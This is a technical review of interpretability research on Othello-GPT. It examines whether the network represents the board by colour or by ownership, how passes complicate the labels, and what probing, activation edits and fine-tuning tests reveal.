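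Without passes, we can therefore order the candidates by how much detail they contain. The list of moves determines the board, the board determines the continuation tree, and the tree determines the next legal moves. Each step can lose information. For example, Li and colleagues note that different lists of moves can lead to the same board. The absolute and relative boards are equally detailed, so the choice between them is not about how much detail the network represents.

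### What "mine" means when a player passes

So far, "mine" has meant the colour of the player about to move (the next-player reading). It could instead mean the opposite of the colour played last (the last-disc reading), or it could depend only on the move number, being black after an even number of moves and white after an odd number (the move-number reading). These are different claims about what the network tracks, but they give the same labels until a player passes.

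Suppose nobody passes during the first 50 moves, so White plays move 50. Black then plays move 51, which leaves White without a legal move. White passes, Black plays move 52, and the players then alternate again. The table shows which colour is "mine" under each reading.

| Position | Last disc played by | Next player | Opposite of last disc | Move number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After move 50 | White | Black | Black | Black |
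| After move 51 (White must pass) | Black | Black | White | White |
| After move 52 | Black | White | White | Black |
| After move 53 | White | Black | Black | White |

After move 51, Black is about to play again, so the next-player reading makes Black's discs "mine". The other two readings make White's discs "mine". After move 52, Black has just moved and White is next, so the last-disc reading agrees with the next-player reading again. The last-disc reading therefore fails only at the pass, while the move-number reading keeps giving the wrong next player until another pass corrects it.

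The disc-count argument also fails after a pass. After move 52 there are 56 discs, an even number, but White is to move. If another game reached the same absolute board without a pass, Black would be to move, so one absolute board would correspond to two relative boards. The relative board would still be enough to determine the legal moves, but the absolute board would determine them only when combined with whose turn it is.

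The next-player reading requires more computation than the other two. After move 51, the network must determine that White has no legal move before it can identify Black as the next player. It therefore has to check the legal moves with White's discs as "mine" before it can decide whose discs are "mine". The last-disc reading doesn't require this check for the current turn, although it does depend on tracking any earlier passes. The move-number reading doesn't require the board.

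### How the training games and the probes treat passes

Nanda and Garg disagree about whether the network's input marks passes. Li and colleagues describe a vocabulary with a token for each playable square and no others, which supports Garg's view that passes are not marked.

Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, trained a new network with the same architecture on five million random games. Like Nanda, Baldwin lists an extra token for passing, but passes seem not to appear in the move lists. Baldwin explains that the length of the list normally reveals whose turn it is, but that this fails when a player passes and the opponent places two discs in a row. If every pass had its own token, the list would have one entry for every turn, and its length would still reveal whose turn it is. The extra token may have had another purpose, such as filling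 the space after a game that ended early.

If passes are unmarked, a reader has to use the rules to work out who played each disc in a list of moves. After move 51 in the example, we can say either that White is to move and must pass, or that Black is to move. Both descriptions lead to the same possible next squares, so the training data fits both equally well.

Researchers have also used different definitions of "mine", often without saying what happens at a pass. Nanda and colleagues say that the network represents the board relative to the current player, but they assign the labels by odd and even timesteps, which is the move-number reading, and do not mention passes when describing the labels. Baldwin defines the two labels as the colour about to place a disc and the colour that has just placed one. When White passes, Black fits both definitions, so Black's discs would be both "mine"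 and "theirs" and White's would be neither. Baldwin recognises part of the problem, warning in a footnote that converting the labels is "more subtle" than reversing every other board.

The probes' high accuracy does not show whether the network follows the next player or the move number, because positions where the two differ may be very rare. Suppose the network followed the next player while the probe's labels followed the move number. After an unmatched pass, the probe would appear to get almost every disc wrong, or about nine squares in ten that late in the game. The best probe of Nanda and colleagues mislabelled only 0.4% of squares overall. That error rate is consistent with a network that follows the move number, but also with one that follows the next player, if fewer than one test position in 200 came after an unmatched pass. They also report that accuracy falls towards the end of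 the game, when passes are most common. Wrong labels after passes could explain some of that fall, if the test games included passes.

Baldwin came closer to testing the question by training probes to read which colour would play next. The probes were more than 99% accurate, and Baldwin suggests that the network may have learned an explicit representation of the turn to handle passes. But this accuracy was measured across all positions together, and a rule that only checks whether the move number is odd or even might do nearly as well. If one game in ten contained a pass, and the rule got five positions wrong in each of those games on average, it would be wrong in only 0.5 of the 59 positions per game, or about 0.8%. Passes could be more or less frequent than this.

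Garg separately scored Othello-GPT's predictions directly after a pass and found that they are still nearly always legal. At that point, both the last-disc and move-number readings would make White's discs "mine", although White has no legal move. Othello-GPT must therefore have some way to find Black's moves. It might change the ownership labels after detecting that White cannot move, or it might keep the labels and use a separate set of computations for the player whose discs are not "mine". Both would give the same predictions, so the predictions can't show which one it does.

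There seems to be no published score for ownership probes on these positions alone, although the test would be simple. An experimenter could train a linear mine/theirs probe only on positions from before any pass, where all three readings give the same labels, so the training would not favour any of them. The experimenter could then run the probe on positions at a pass and on the following turns, and compare its outputs with the table. If it labelled Black's discs "mine" after move 51, the network's code would follow the next player. If it labelled them "theirs" after move 51, its output after move 52 would separate the other two readings. "Theirs" again would fit the last-disc reading, and "mine" would fit the move-number reading.

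The experimenter should run this test at every layer, because the result may change from one layer to the next. Early layers might represent White as the player to move after move 51, and the labels might reverse only in later layers, once the network has computed that White has no legal move.

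## Which colour scheme does the network's own computation follow?

Probes show which labels an experimenter can read from the activations, but not which labels the network's later layers respond to. Researchers have studied this by editing the represented board during a run and checking the predicted moves, and by tracing how individual attention heads and neurons read and write the board. The edits succeed with either set of labels, so on their own they are weak evidence about the colour scheme. Neurons are better evidence, because each one always writes the same vector, whichever player has just moved.

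### Editing one square

Li and colleagues made their edits through the nonlinear probe with the labels black, white and empty. Each small step moved the activations *x* in the direction that reduced the gap *G* between the probe's answer and the new state they had chosen for a square:

*x*′ = *x* − α ∂*G*/∂*x*,

where α sets the size of the step. They changed only the vector for the latest move, starting from the output of the fourth layer, and made a fresh edit after every later layer.

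Later layers need fresh edits because they still receive information from before the change, including the unedited vectors of earlier moves. In one example, Li and colleagues changed the disc on C4, and the next layer restored its original colour. This stopped only after they edited further layers.

Nanda and colleagues replaced the whole procedure with one addition per layer:

*x*′ = *x* + α*v*,

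where *v* is the linear probe's direction for "mine", "theirs" or "empty" on the chosen square. They also found that they had to edit enough layers before the predictions changed.

Both studies scored the edits in the same way. If the altered board has *N* legal moves, the experimenters take the network's *N* most probable moves and count the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Each illegal move takes the place of a legal one, so it adds two errors. The table gives the average number of errors that Nanda and colleagues report for 1,000 test cases. "No edit" is the average when the network's original predictions are compared with the legal moves on the altered board.

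| Change to the board | No edit | Gradient steps, black/white probe | Added direction, mine/theirs probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a disc over | 2.723 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Without an edit, the network gets about 1.4 moves wrong per position. Adding the ownership direction reduces this to one wrong move in every 20 positions, or one in every 100 if the edit removes a disc.

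Li and colleagues reported similar figures, with average errors falling from 2.68 to 0.12 on positions that can arise in a legal game and from 2.59 to 0.06 on positions that cannot. Nanda and colleagues also ran their edit on 1,000 positions from after move 30, and average errors fell from 1.988 to 0.112. The board directions therefore still affect the predictions late in the game, although by then the correct moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board.

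The first version of the linear edit was less reliable. Nanda measured how far the activations pointed along a square's ownership direction after layer 4 (the fifth, counting from 0) and reversed the sign of that number. This worked well in his first example, but other examples needed a stronger edit or an earlier layer, and the newly legal moves tended to get lower scores than moves that had been legal all along. Changing two discs at once worked only partly. These were case studies, and he calls them the weakest part of his investigation. Baldwin later reported near-perfect edits with linear probe directions.

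Li and colleagues also used their edits to map which squares matter for a predicted move. They changed each square in turn and recorded how far the move's probability fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares with large effects were precisely the ones that made the move legal, while many other squares also mattered in the network trained on tournament games.

### Why success at one position does not choose a scheme

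Suppose Black has opened with C4 and White is to move. An experimenter edits the disc on C4 to belong to White. In absolute terms the disc has changed from black to white, and in relative terms from "theirs" to "mine". Both descriptions give the same board and the same legal moves. White keeps C3, C5 and E3 and gains E6 and F4. The score depends only on these moves, so it can't show whether the edit changed a colour or an owner.

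This also explains how a black/white probe could edit activations that store ownership. In the earlier notation, a disc's colour is *c* = *r* × *p*, where *r* is its ownership and *p* is the player to move. Making *c* more white therefore means making *r* more "mine" on White's turns, when *p* is −1, and less "mine" on Black's turns. If the nonlinear probe multiplies the two quantities, its gradient has the right sign for each turn.

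The gradient could instead change the probe's output by altering *p*, but that would not produce the right moves. If later layers did not use *p*, the predictions would stay the same, and if they used it to work out the legal moves, changing it would affect the whole board. The low error rates suggest that the edits mostly changed the ownership of the chosen disc.

Nanda and colleagues' linear edits use one "mine" direction per square for both players. Adding it makes a disc black when Black is to move and white when White is to move. If the direction stood for "black", the edits would fail on White's turns, leaving about 2.7 errors in each of those cases. The edits average 0.10 errors, so at most about 4% of cases could be such failures. White is to move in roughly half the positions of a game, so unless nearly all the test cases had Black to move, the same direction must work for both players.

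The edits therefore support the view that the network stores ownership, but they don't show how later layers use it. Those layers could combine ownership with whose turn it is to recover the absolute colours, then work out the legal moves from those. Changing *r* would then also change *c*, and the predictions would still match the altered board.

### A sharper test across turns

A sharper test would copy the code for one square from a run where Black is to move into a run where White is to move. Nanda trained separate probes for the two players' turns, and their directions were almost exactly opposite, so they lie along almost the same line. An experimenter could measure the activation along this line in the first run and put that value into the second. The two schemes differ only in what a value on the line stands for, so using it favours neither.

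If the disc on D4 is black in the second run, it is "theirs" for White, and the result depends on the disc in the first run.

| D4 in the first run (Black to move) | Prediction if the code is relative | Prediction if the code is absolute |
|---|---|---|
| Black, or "mine" | D4 becomes White's, and the legal moves change to match | No change |
| White, or "theirs" | No change | D4 becomes White's, and the legal moves change to match |

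The experimenter would need positions where the owner of D4 affects which moves are legal, and would have to repeat the copy at later layers to keep those layers from restoring the original value.

The test could also use the whole board. After C4 and C3, Black may play C2, D3, E6 or F5. If it were White's turn with the same discs, the legal moves would be B4, C5, D6, E3 and F4. If we copied the code for all 64 squares into a run with White to move, a relative code should produce the first list and an absolute code the second. The lists share no moves, so even a rough result would be easy to interpret.

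Neither Li and colleagues nor Nanda and colleagues describe copying the board code from one player's turn to the other's. They change activations within a single run, by following a probe's gradient or adding a probe's direction. Nanda also copied activations between two runs to find the source of a predicted move, but both runs had the same number of moves. His nearest result is that a probe trained on Black's turns could decode the board on White's turns once he swapped its outputs. This makes the relative prediction much more likely, but it is evidence only of what a probe can decode, not of how the network's later layers respond, which the copying test would show.

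The copying test would also remove the need to choose how strong to make the edit, because the copied value is one the network itself produced in another run. Nanda tried multiplying the reversed value by factors from 0 to 16, and Nanda and colleagues also had to set a scale.

### How the network builds the board

The network already treats the two players' moves differently in its first layer. An attention head gives each earlier move a weight that determines how much the move contributes to the head's output. Nanda and colleagues found that two of the first layer's eight heads use only moves made by the player about to move, while three use only the opponent's.

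After move 20, for example, Black is to move, so a head for the opponent's moves attends to White's moves (20, 18, 16 and so on). After move 21, it attends to Black's (21, 19, 17 and so on). A head that followed a fixed colour would attend to the same player's moves throughout the game, such as the odd-numbered ones for Black.

These heads probably do not track passes. In the first layer, each vector holds only a move and its place in the list, so a head can separate the players by whether two moves are an odd or even number of places apart, but it cannot use a computed board. If passes are unmarked, a single pass would make the head assign every move before the pass to the wrong player, and later layers would have to correct this. The heads are therefore consistent with a relative scheme based on counting moves, but they do not show that the finished board is relative to the actual next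 player.

The heads also carry the information about which squares are empty, by passing on which moves have been played. For a move *m* and a head *h*, Nanda and colleagues write the vector that the head passes on as

PLAYED*ₕ*(*m*) = Emb(*m*) *Vₕ* *Oₕ*,

where Emb(*m*) is the token's learned code and *Vₕ* and *Oₕ* are two of the head's weight matrices. Adding this vector, which is nearly opposite to the probe's "empty" direction, marks the square as occupied. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* reaches the same account by tracing one square in one game.

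Nanda and colleagues checked the account on 4,569 partial games that included a move on A4. They replaced that move with another that kept the sequence legal, and measured how each head's contribution to the "empty" reading for A4 changed. Different heads were responsible depending on whether the player about to move or the opponent had played there. An empty square is the same in both colour schemes, but Othello-GPT carries the information about it through heads that distinguish the player about to move from the opponent.

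Captures are harder to track. Nanda and colleagues trained a probe to find newly captured discs, which they label FLIPPED. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed captures and false alarms, was 97%. They then subtracted the FLIPPED direction for a newly captured disc from the activations. If the network uses this direction, its predictions should match a board on which the disc had not been turned over. The average error was 0.486, compared with 1.686 without the edit.

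The capture edit removes about 71% of the errors, while adding an ownership direction removes about 96% on the main benchmark. The percentages come from different sets of positions, but the capture edit seems less complete.

It is also unclear whether FLIPPED is a separate part of the network's calculation. Newly captured discs are always "theirs", so a probe for captures could partly pick up the "theirs" direction. Subtracting FLIPPED might work by making the disc less "theirs". In either case, the same subtraction has to turn some discs from white to black and others from black to white, depending on who made the capture, as we would expect from a relative code.

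### A rule that works for either player

*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* traces a small part of the capture calculation to individual neurons. It starts with an early position in which the ownership of a disc on C4 is unclear after the first layer, but reads correctly as "theirs" after the second. (The square names here follow the note's own labels. A4, B4, C4 and D4 lie on a line that runs inwards from the edge.)

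A second-layer neuron, L1N421, accounts for part of the change. Playing on A4 activates it, both directly and through a first-layer neuron that detects this move. L1N421 then pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is usually right because a move on A4 often captures discs along that line. If B4 is empty, the move can't capture along that line, and another first-layer neuron stops L1N421 from firing. Three attention heads supply information about whether anyone has played on B4. This rule accounts for 20–25% of the change in the reading for C4, according to the note's estimate.

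The rule is not always correct. In a sample of 50 games, the neuron stayed inactive in the six where B4 or C4 was empty when a player took A4. In another seven, the move captured discs in another direction or only part of the way along the line, so at least one of the two squares held a disc that was "mine", but the neuron still fired. In these seven games, the early layers often represented the wrong owner or no clear one, and later layers corrected this.

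These seven mistakes are evidence about the colour scheme. Going by the move numbers, White had played on A4 in four of the games and Black in three, and the neuron pushed the squares towards "theirs" in all seven. A neuron's output weights are fixed, so each time it fires it adds some multiple of the same vector. If that vector meant "white", the neuron would push discs towards white even when Black had just captured them. With a relative code, the same neuron can handle captures by either player.

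This argument does not depend much on the choice of labels. The note uses Nanda's ownership directions to interpret the neuron's output, but the neuron responds to a move on A4 by either player with the same output. With an absolute code, the network would need separate neurons for Black's and White's moves, or a later step that reversed the output on alternate turns.

The note also conjectures that the network builds the whole board from very many rules of this kind. On this view, which researchers call the "bag of heuristics", Othello-GPT adds up the effects of many local rules instead of using a single procedure for captures. Each rule is often right, and other rules outweigh its mistakes. One traced rule is weak evidence for a claim about the whole network. But if the view is correct, the relative scheme would be useful throughout the calculation, because each local rule could work for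 both players.

### How later layers read the board

If later layers converted ownership back into colour, their neurons should respond to fixed colours. Neuron 1393 in layer 5, which led Nanda to the new labels, does not. He compared its input weights with the probe's directions and found the same pattern he had already seen in its activity: C1 empty, D2 "theirs" and E3 "mine". The neuron can therefore respond to ownership directly, without a conversion to colour.

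Earlier work had found neurons in layers 4 to 6 that detect patterns making particular moves legal. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) extended this search to the whole network in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict how active the neuron would be from a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the position. The questions could cover whether a square was mine, theirs or empty, where the latest move was and which discs it had captured. Each prediction used at most four questions.

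For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the tree accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity (an *R*² above 0.7). Singh and colleagues did not train trees on black and white labels for comparison, so they did not directly test which labels work better. But the result is more informative on this question because their trees received no information about whose turn it was.

Consider a neuron that fires whenever D2 is black and E3 is white. On White's turns this means "D2 is theirs, E3 is mine", and on Black's turns it means the reverse. A tree that can see only ownership would find that the neuron fires in about half the positions with either pattern. The best it could do is predict a value halfway between firing and not firing. If the patterns together appear in a fraction *q* of positions, the highest possible *R*² is

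1 − 1/(2 − *q*),

which is never more than 0.5. This calculation assumes that the neuron is either on or off and that each pattern is equally common on both players' turns. Under those assumptions, a neuron that responds to fixed colours in this way could not pass the 0.7 threshold. Some of the 913 neurons may respond only to empty squares or to the latest move, which would fit either scheme. Any that respond to who holds a disc are very likely to follow ownership.

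Singh and colleagues also replaced these neurons' activity with the trees' predictions, across several layers at a time, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing the same neurons sharply reduced accuracy, especially in layers 5 and 6. The trees' predictions depend only on relative labels and the latest move, so the network evidently does not need these neurons to carry the discs' absolute colours.

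A more detailed experiment switched off the neurons that matched one particular pattern for a square, such as a diagonal capture. It then compared positions where this pattern made the square legal with positions where a different line did. For the 48 squares outside the central 4×4 block, the square's average probability fell by 0.062 in the first group and 0.031 in the second. It fell to less than 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the first group and 0.76% of the second. The neurons therefore contribute to the rule that their trees describe, but the square usually kept much of its probability, so other parts of the network must contribute as well. More than half of the neurons in layer 5 do not fit a short rule closely enough to pass the threshold.

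### Is there a second copy of the board?

The network could still hold another copy of the board that these neurons do not use. To look for one, Singh and colleagues trained a linear probe for each square on the output of layer 5, using 50,000 games. The probes were 99.4% accurate on 10,000 test games. They then removed the directions the probes used and trained new probes on what was left. Accuracy fell to 33%, which they interpret as random performance and as confirmation that the network represents the board only once.

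The description of this test does not specify the labels, but they must be relative. Linear probes for black, white and empty reach only about 75% on this network, so they could not have scored the 99.4% reported for this test.

The 33% figure is odd. It would be chance if the three labels were equally common, but always answering "empty" would score about 47%. Singh and colleagues may have calculated accuracy for each label and then averaged the results, or the second set of probes may have trained badly. The drop is still very large, but the exact figure isn't a reliable measure of how much information remained.

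This test is also poorly suited to finding a second copy in absolute colours. The new probes tested for ownership, which a linear probe can't recover from colour and turn, so they might have missed such a copy even if it had survived the removal. The better evidence against an absolute copy is still that linear black/white probes fail on the intact network. Neither result rules out a copy in nonlinear form.

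### One ownership code for all 64 squares

A linear probe learns three separate directions for each square, or 192 in total, and nothing in its design relates "D4 is mine" to "E4 is mine". *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* tests whether these directions share a simpler structure. Its probes learn one code *uₛ* for each square *s* and one code *fₖ* for each label *k*. They also learn to convert the activations *x* into a matrix *B*(*x*), which records the current pairing of squares and labels. The score for a label on a square is

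*uₛ*ᵀ *B*(*x*) *fₖ*.

All 64 squares therefore have to use the same three label codes. The paper calls these "colour" codes, but they stand for current player, opponent and empty, so they are the relative labels.

The probe with shared codes reaches 99% accuracy using 52 numbers for each square and two for each label. It has 56,582 weights, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary linear probes. One axis of the label codes separates empty squares from occupied ones, and the other separates the current player's discs from the opponent's. A single contrast between "mine" and "theirs" can therefore be used for every square.

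The researchers also used these probes to edit the board. They replaced one square's label code with another and converted the change back into activations. On 1,000 test positions, this gave almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once. Ordinary linear edits did equally well. For both methods, they tried a range of edit strengths on each position, which makes success easier than using one fixed strength.

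The square codes reflect the layout of the board, which the network was never given. About 60% of the squares with the most similar codes are neighbours on the board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explains 54% of the variation in how similar their codes are. This figure falls to 24% when the researchers replace the network's activations with random codes for the same boards, so the geometry does not come only from the probe or from typical Othello positions.

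These results don't settle which colour scheme the network uses, because the probe uses relative labels from the start. *B*(*x*) is a weighted sum of the activations, and so is every score, which makes this a linear probe with extra restrictions. It would fail on black and white labels for the same reason as the other linear probes. The researchers show that the linear directions can be factored into separate codes for squares and owners. They do not claim that Othello-GPT itself keeps these codes separate, and they leave open whether its own calculations use this factoring.

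## Does the network track the board, or only what decides the next legal moves?

Othello-GPT and similar networks represent most of the discs that have no effect on the next legal moves, apparently including some that can never affect play again. A network could predict legal moves perfectly without representing these discs. They represent the discs that do affect the next move more accurately, and late in the game they often get the moves right before they get the whole board right.

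### Learning a new task about boards

The main evidence that the network tracks only what decides the next legal moves comes from Vafa and colleagues, who tested how a trained network learns a new task rather than what its activations contain. They took networks that already predicted Othello moves and fine-tuned them (trained them a little further) to predict a random label of 0 or 1 for each board. A network that organises games by their boards should give the same label to any two lists of moves that lead to the same board.

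They created 100 tasks of this kind, with 100 examples each, and fine-tuned each network separately on every task. They then compared its predictions for pairs of move lists. If φ(*x*) is the board that a list *x* leads to and *m*(*x*) is the label the network predicts for it, the two scores are

R-IB = P(*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′), given that φ(*x*) = φ(*x*′))

D-IB = 1 − P(*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′), given that φ(*x*) ≠ φ(*x*′)).

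"IB" stands for inductive bias, a learner's tendency to generalise in some ways rather than others. R-IB is high if the network *respects* the board by giving identical boards the same label, and D-IB is high if it *distinguishes* different boards. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Neither score is enough alone. For example, a network that always predicted 0 would have a perfect R-IB without distinguishing any boards.

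| Network | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, trained on Othello | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, trained on Othello |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

The untrained networks went into fine-tuning with random weights. (The last four networks read a sequence one item at a time and carry a running summary forward, while a transformer can look back at every earlier item.)

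Training on Othello didn't make the transformer treat identical boards more consistently, and it made all five networks worse at telling different boards apart. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks don't use the board when they learn new tasks, even though the trained transformer's top prediction is a legal move 99.9% of the time.

The untrained transformer's surprisingly high scores may be due to the choice of test positions. These all come from 210 ten-move openings that play the same ten squares in different orders. The completed openings all have the same squares occupied, but the test also includes the positions along the way, which often have different squares occupied. Even an untrained network preserves some record of which moves have been played, so it could distinguish many of these boards without tracking captures. The test also includes no positions after move 10, and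 its trained transformer is a 12-layer network that Vafa and colleagues trained themselves, not the eight-layer Othello-GPT.

Fine-tuning also shows what a network learns next, which may differ from what its activations already contain. Othello-GPT has separate directions for each square, so two boards that differ by one disc should have similar activations. After only 100 examples, a fine-tuned network would probably give both boards the same label, but the task assigns their labels independently. We might therefore expect a network that represents the board accurately, square by square, to have a low D-IB. The scores also depend on the amount of data. With 500 examples instead of 100, the trained transformer's D-IB rose from 0.624 to 0.853, while its R-IB fell to 0.578.

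Its R-IB is harder to explain this way, because identical boards should get identical labels. The activations must also contain something about how the game reached the board. Othello-GPT's do, since Nanda and colleagues could read from them which discs the latest move had captured. So the test is better evidence that a network represents information beyond the board than that it leaves part of the board out.

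### Are boards with the same legal moves harder to distinguish?

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal moves. To check, they calculated D-IB separately for pairs of different boards that allow the same next moves and for pairs that don't.

| Network | D-IB, same legal moves | D-IB, different legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| RNN | 0.521 | 0.798 |
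| LSTM | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Mamba | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

All five networks are more likely to treat two boards alike if the boards have the same legal moves, and each difference is statistically significant. But a network that grouped boards strictly by legal moves would score 0 in the first column and 1 in the second, and the transformer's two scores are much closer together.

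Grouping by legal moves also explains very little of the transformer's low overall score. That score is 0.624, almost the same as its 0.625 for boards with different legal moves. If the overall score is an average over both kinds of pair, pairs with the same legal moves can make up only about 1% of them. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from boards that a network tracking legal moves should be able to tell apart.

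Boards that share all their legal moves are probably alike in other ways, such as having many of the same discs. A network may confuse them for that reason, which could also explain the gap between the columns. Vafa and colleagues report the split only for trained networks. If untrained networks had the same gap, training on legal moves could not be the cause.

In a second experiment, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to predict the state of every square, then compared the legal moves on the predicted board with those on the true one. The predicted boards often contained errors but still had exactly the right legal moves. The networks in the published results are Mamba models, so this is not direct evidence about transformers.

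If the errors fell on random discs, they would often change the legal moves. In the editing experiments of Nanda and colleagues, flipping one disc changed about 1.4 legal moves on average. The Mamba models' errors therefore seem to fall mostly on discs that don't affect the next legal moves. That fits the legal-moves view, but the errors may also fall there because those discs are harder to track. A disc in the middle of a filled area has often been flipped many times, and it may be too far from any empty square to affect the next move. Whether a board with only these errors should count as wrong depends on what the network is supposed to represent.

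### Correct moves before a correct board

Singh and colleagues summarise the usual account of Othello-GPT as two steps: the network updates the board, then works out the legal moves. If this account were complete, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues tested this on Othello-GPT, using their linear mine/theirs probes to find the first layer at which the probes read all 64 squares correctly. To find the moves, they applied the network's final output weights to each earlier layer, as if the network had stopped there. If *N* moves were legal, they looked for the first layer whose top *N* predictions were all legal.

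From about move 30, the correct moves sometimes came before the correct board, and increasingly often as the game went on. The board probes also became less accurate near the end. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may not compute a perfect board when simpler rules are enough, or that it may rely on simpler rules because it has difficulty computing the board.

The comparison sets a stricter standard for the board, because all 64 squares have to be right. A probe that classifies 99.5% of squares correctly, with independent errors, gets the whole board right only 0.995⁶⁴, or 73%, of the time. Nanda and colleagues tried two looser criteria, one requiring only 90% of the squares to be right and the other only the "minimum set" of squares that make the legal moves playable. In late positions, the legal moves still often came before the board. The second result is especially informative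 because the minimum set leaves out discs that matter only by making other moves illegal.

Very late in the game, the comparison unfairly favours the moves. After 59 moves only one square is empty, so a network can find any legal move just by knowing which square that is. Nanda and colleagues also note that an empty square becomes more likely to be legal as the board fills. But this can't explain the result in the middle of the game. If there are 30 empty squares and eight of them are legal, there are almost six million ways to choose those eight.

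On average, the network's board representation and its move predictions seem to improve together from layer to layer. The next table lists the board probe's accuracy at each layer beside the share of positions where the top prediction was illegal. The published accuracy figures have been moved to the layers they probably belong to.

| After layer | Squares labelled correctly (%) | Top prediction illegal (%) |
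|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9 | 21.5 |
| 2 | 94.8 | 15.2 |
| 3 | 97.2 | 11.2 |
| 4 | 98.3 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 99.0 | 4.9 |
| 6 | 99.4 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 99.6 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 99.5 | 0.1 |

After one layer, the network's top prediction is already a legal move in more than three quarters of positions, although its board representation still has about six wrong squares on average. Nanda and colleagues propose that Othello-GPT has several circuits for finding legal moves, some of which don't need the whole board. Alternatively, it may make a rough prediction with simple rules in the early layers and use the board to refine it later.

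The edits by Nanda and colleagues also worked after move 30, so the network still uses the ownership directions late in the game, even when it could find the legal moves in a simpler way. But these edits can't show that it uses the *whole* board. If a disc doesn't affect the next legal moves, editing it should leave the predicted moves unchanged whether the network uses that disc or ignores it.

### Discs that do not affect the next move

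The simplest evidence that the network tracks the full board is the accuracy of the probes. They classify 99.5% of squares correctly, an average of only 0.3 errors per 64-square board. This is far more detail than the next move usually requires. Remembering who placed each disc cannot alone explain this accuracy, because Garg found that such a record leaves about a fifth of squares wrong.

An average could still hide a weakness on the discs that don't affect the next legal moves. We can check this roughly at the end of the game, using results from Cao and colleagues. They trained a linear mine/theirs probe on games of exactly 60 moves, with 58 positions from each game. The probe was 99.37% accurate, which is about 23 wrong labels per game across the 58 positions.

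In the last of the 58 positions, only one square is empty. Depending on where it is, between 38 and 42 of the 63 discs share no row, column or diagonal with it, so they can't affect any remaining move. If the activations contained nothing about who owns these discs, a probe would have to guess and would get about 20 wrong in this position alone, which is most of the number it actually gets wrong in an entire game. Even if the activations recorded who placed each disc, which gives the right owner about 65% of the time, the probe would still get about 14 wrong. It would make similar errors in the positions just before, where many discs are also out of reach. Othello-GPT therefore doesn't seem to stop tracking who owns a disc as soon as that disc can no longer affect the game's remaining moves.

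*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* trained a transformer on random games and compared how well linear probes could read the squares that affect the next legal moves and the squares that don't. The probes were more accurate on the squares that affect the next legal moves at every layer, and the gap grew in deeper layers. But they also read the other squares better than chance, so the network represents more than what decides the next legal moves, though less accurately.

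### Why training preserves the other discs

The same study explains why a network would learn about squares that its next prediction doesn't need. During training, an error at any point in the game slightly changes the weights, and these changes can affect a square's representation in three ways.

Training could teach the network to track a square in three ways. In *direct learning*, training reduces the error in the very next prediction, so the network should learn to track only squares that affect that prediction. In *pre-caching*, training can teach the network to store information in the vectors of earlier moves, because its attention heads can use those vectors when it predicts a later move. In *circuit sharing*, the network uses the same weights at every move, so if it learns to track D4 because D4 matters at move 20, it will also track D4 at move 30, whether or not D4 matters then.

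To measure these effects, the researchers took a probe's direction *w* for a square and compared the activations *r* of the network partway through training with the activations *r*\* of the finished network. The gap between them is

½(*w* · *r* − *w* · *r*\*)².

They repeated the whole training run with the same random seed and calculated how much each source of training signal reduced this gap at every step. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the totals. A positive value means the source helped the network represent the squares.

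| Source of training signal | Squares that affect the next moves | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

Direct learning has no clear effect on squares that don't affect the next moves, which explains why the network represents them less well. The other two sources help with those squares, and circuit sharing seems to help more. The researchers offer this as an explanation for Vafa and colleagues' results, since direct learning would make a network better at distinguishing boards when their next legal moves differ.

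The two indirect sources favour different kinds of information. Pre-caching favours information that later moves will depend on, so it can lead the network to represent more of the continuation tree than the first set of moves. Circuit sharing can preserve information even about a disc that will never matter again, because the weights that track it were useful earlier.

### Tasks that need the whole board

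Some of the best evidence that the networks track the board comes from Vafa and colleagues themselves. As well as fine-tuning their networks on random labels, they fine-tuned them on three tasks that have little to do with legal moves. The networks had to predict which colour had more discs, whether Black had more discs in the top or bottom half of the board, and how Black's discs compared along the edges. Pre-training on Othello made all five kinds of network more accurate on all three tasks. These are the transformer's results.

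| Task | Untrained (%) | Trained on Othello (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Which colour has more discs | 75.4 | 95.6 |
| Top or bottom half | 85.5 | 96.5 |
| Edges | 96.7 | 99.6 |

A network that had learned only the next legal moves might improve a little on these tasks, because legal moves give some clues about who holds which discs. But it's hard to see how those clues could reduce the errors on the first task from about 25% to 4%. The network must have learned something about the discs that it could reuse, although it may have needed fine-tuning to combine that information.

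Vafa and colleagues instead use these tasks to support their two scores. They combine the scores into the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB) and report that it correlates strongly with accuracy on the new tasks (0.48, 0.65 and 0.96). They conclude that networks with a stronger bias towards the board do better. But they omit the signs of the correlations. Recalculating them from the published scores gives the same sizes, but all three are negative, so networks with higher ratios did worse.

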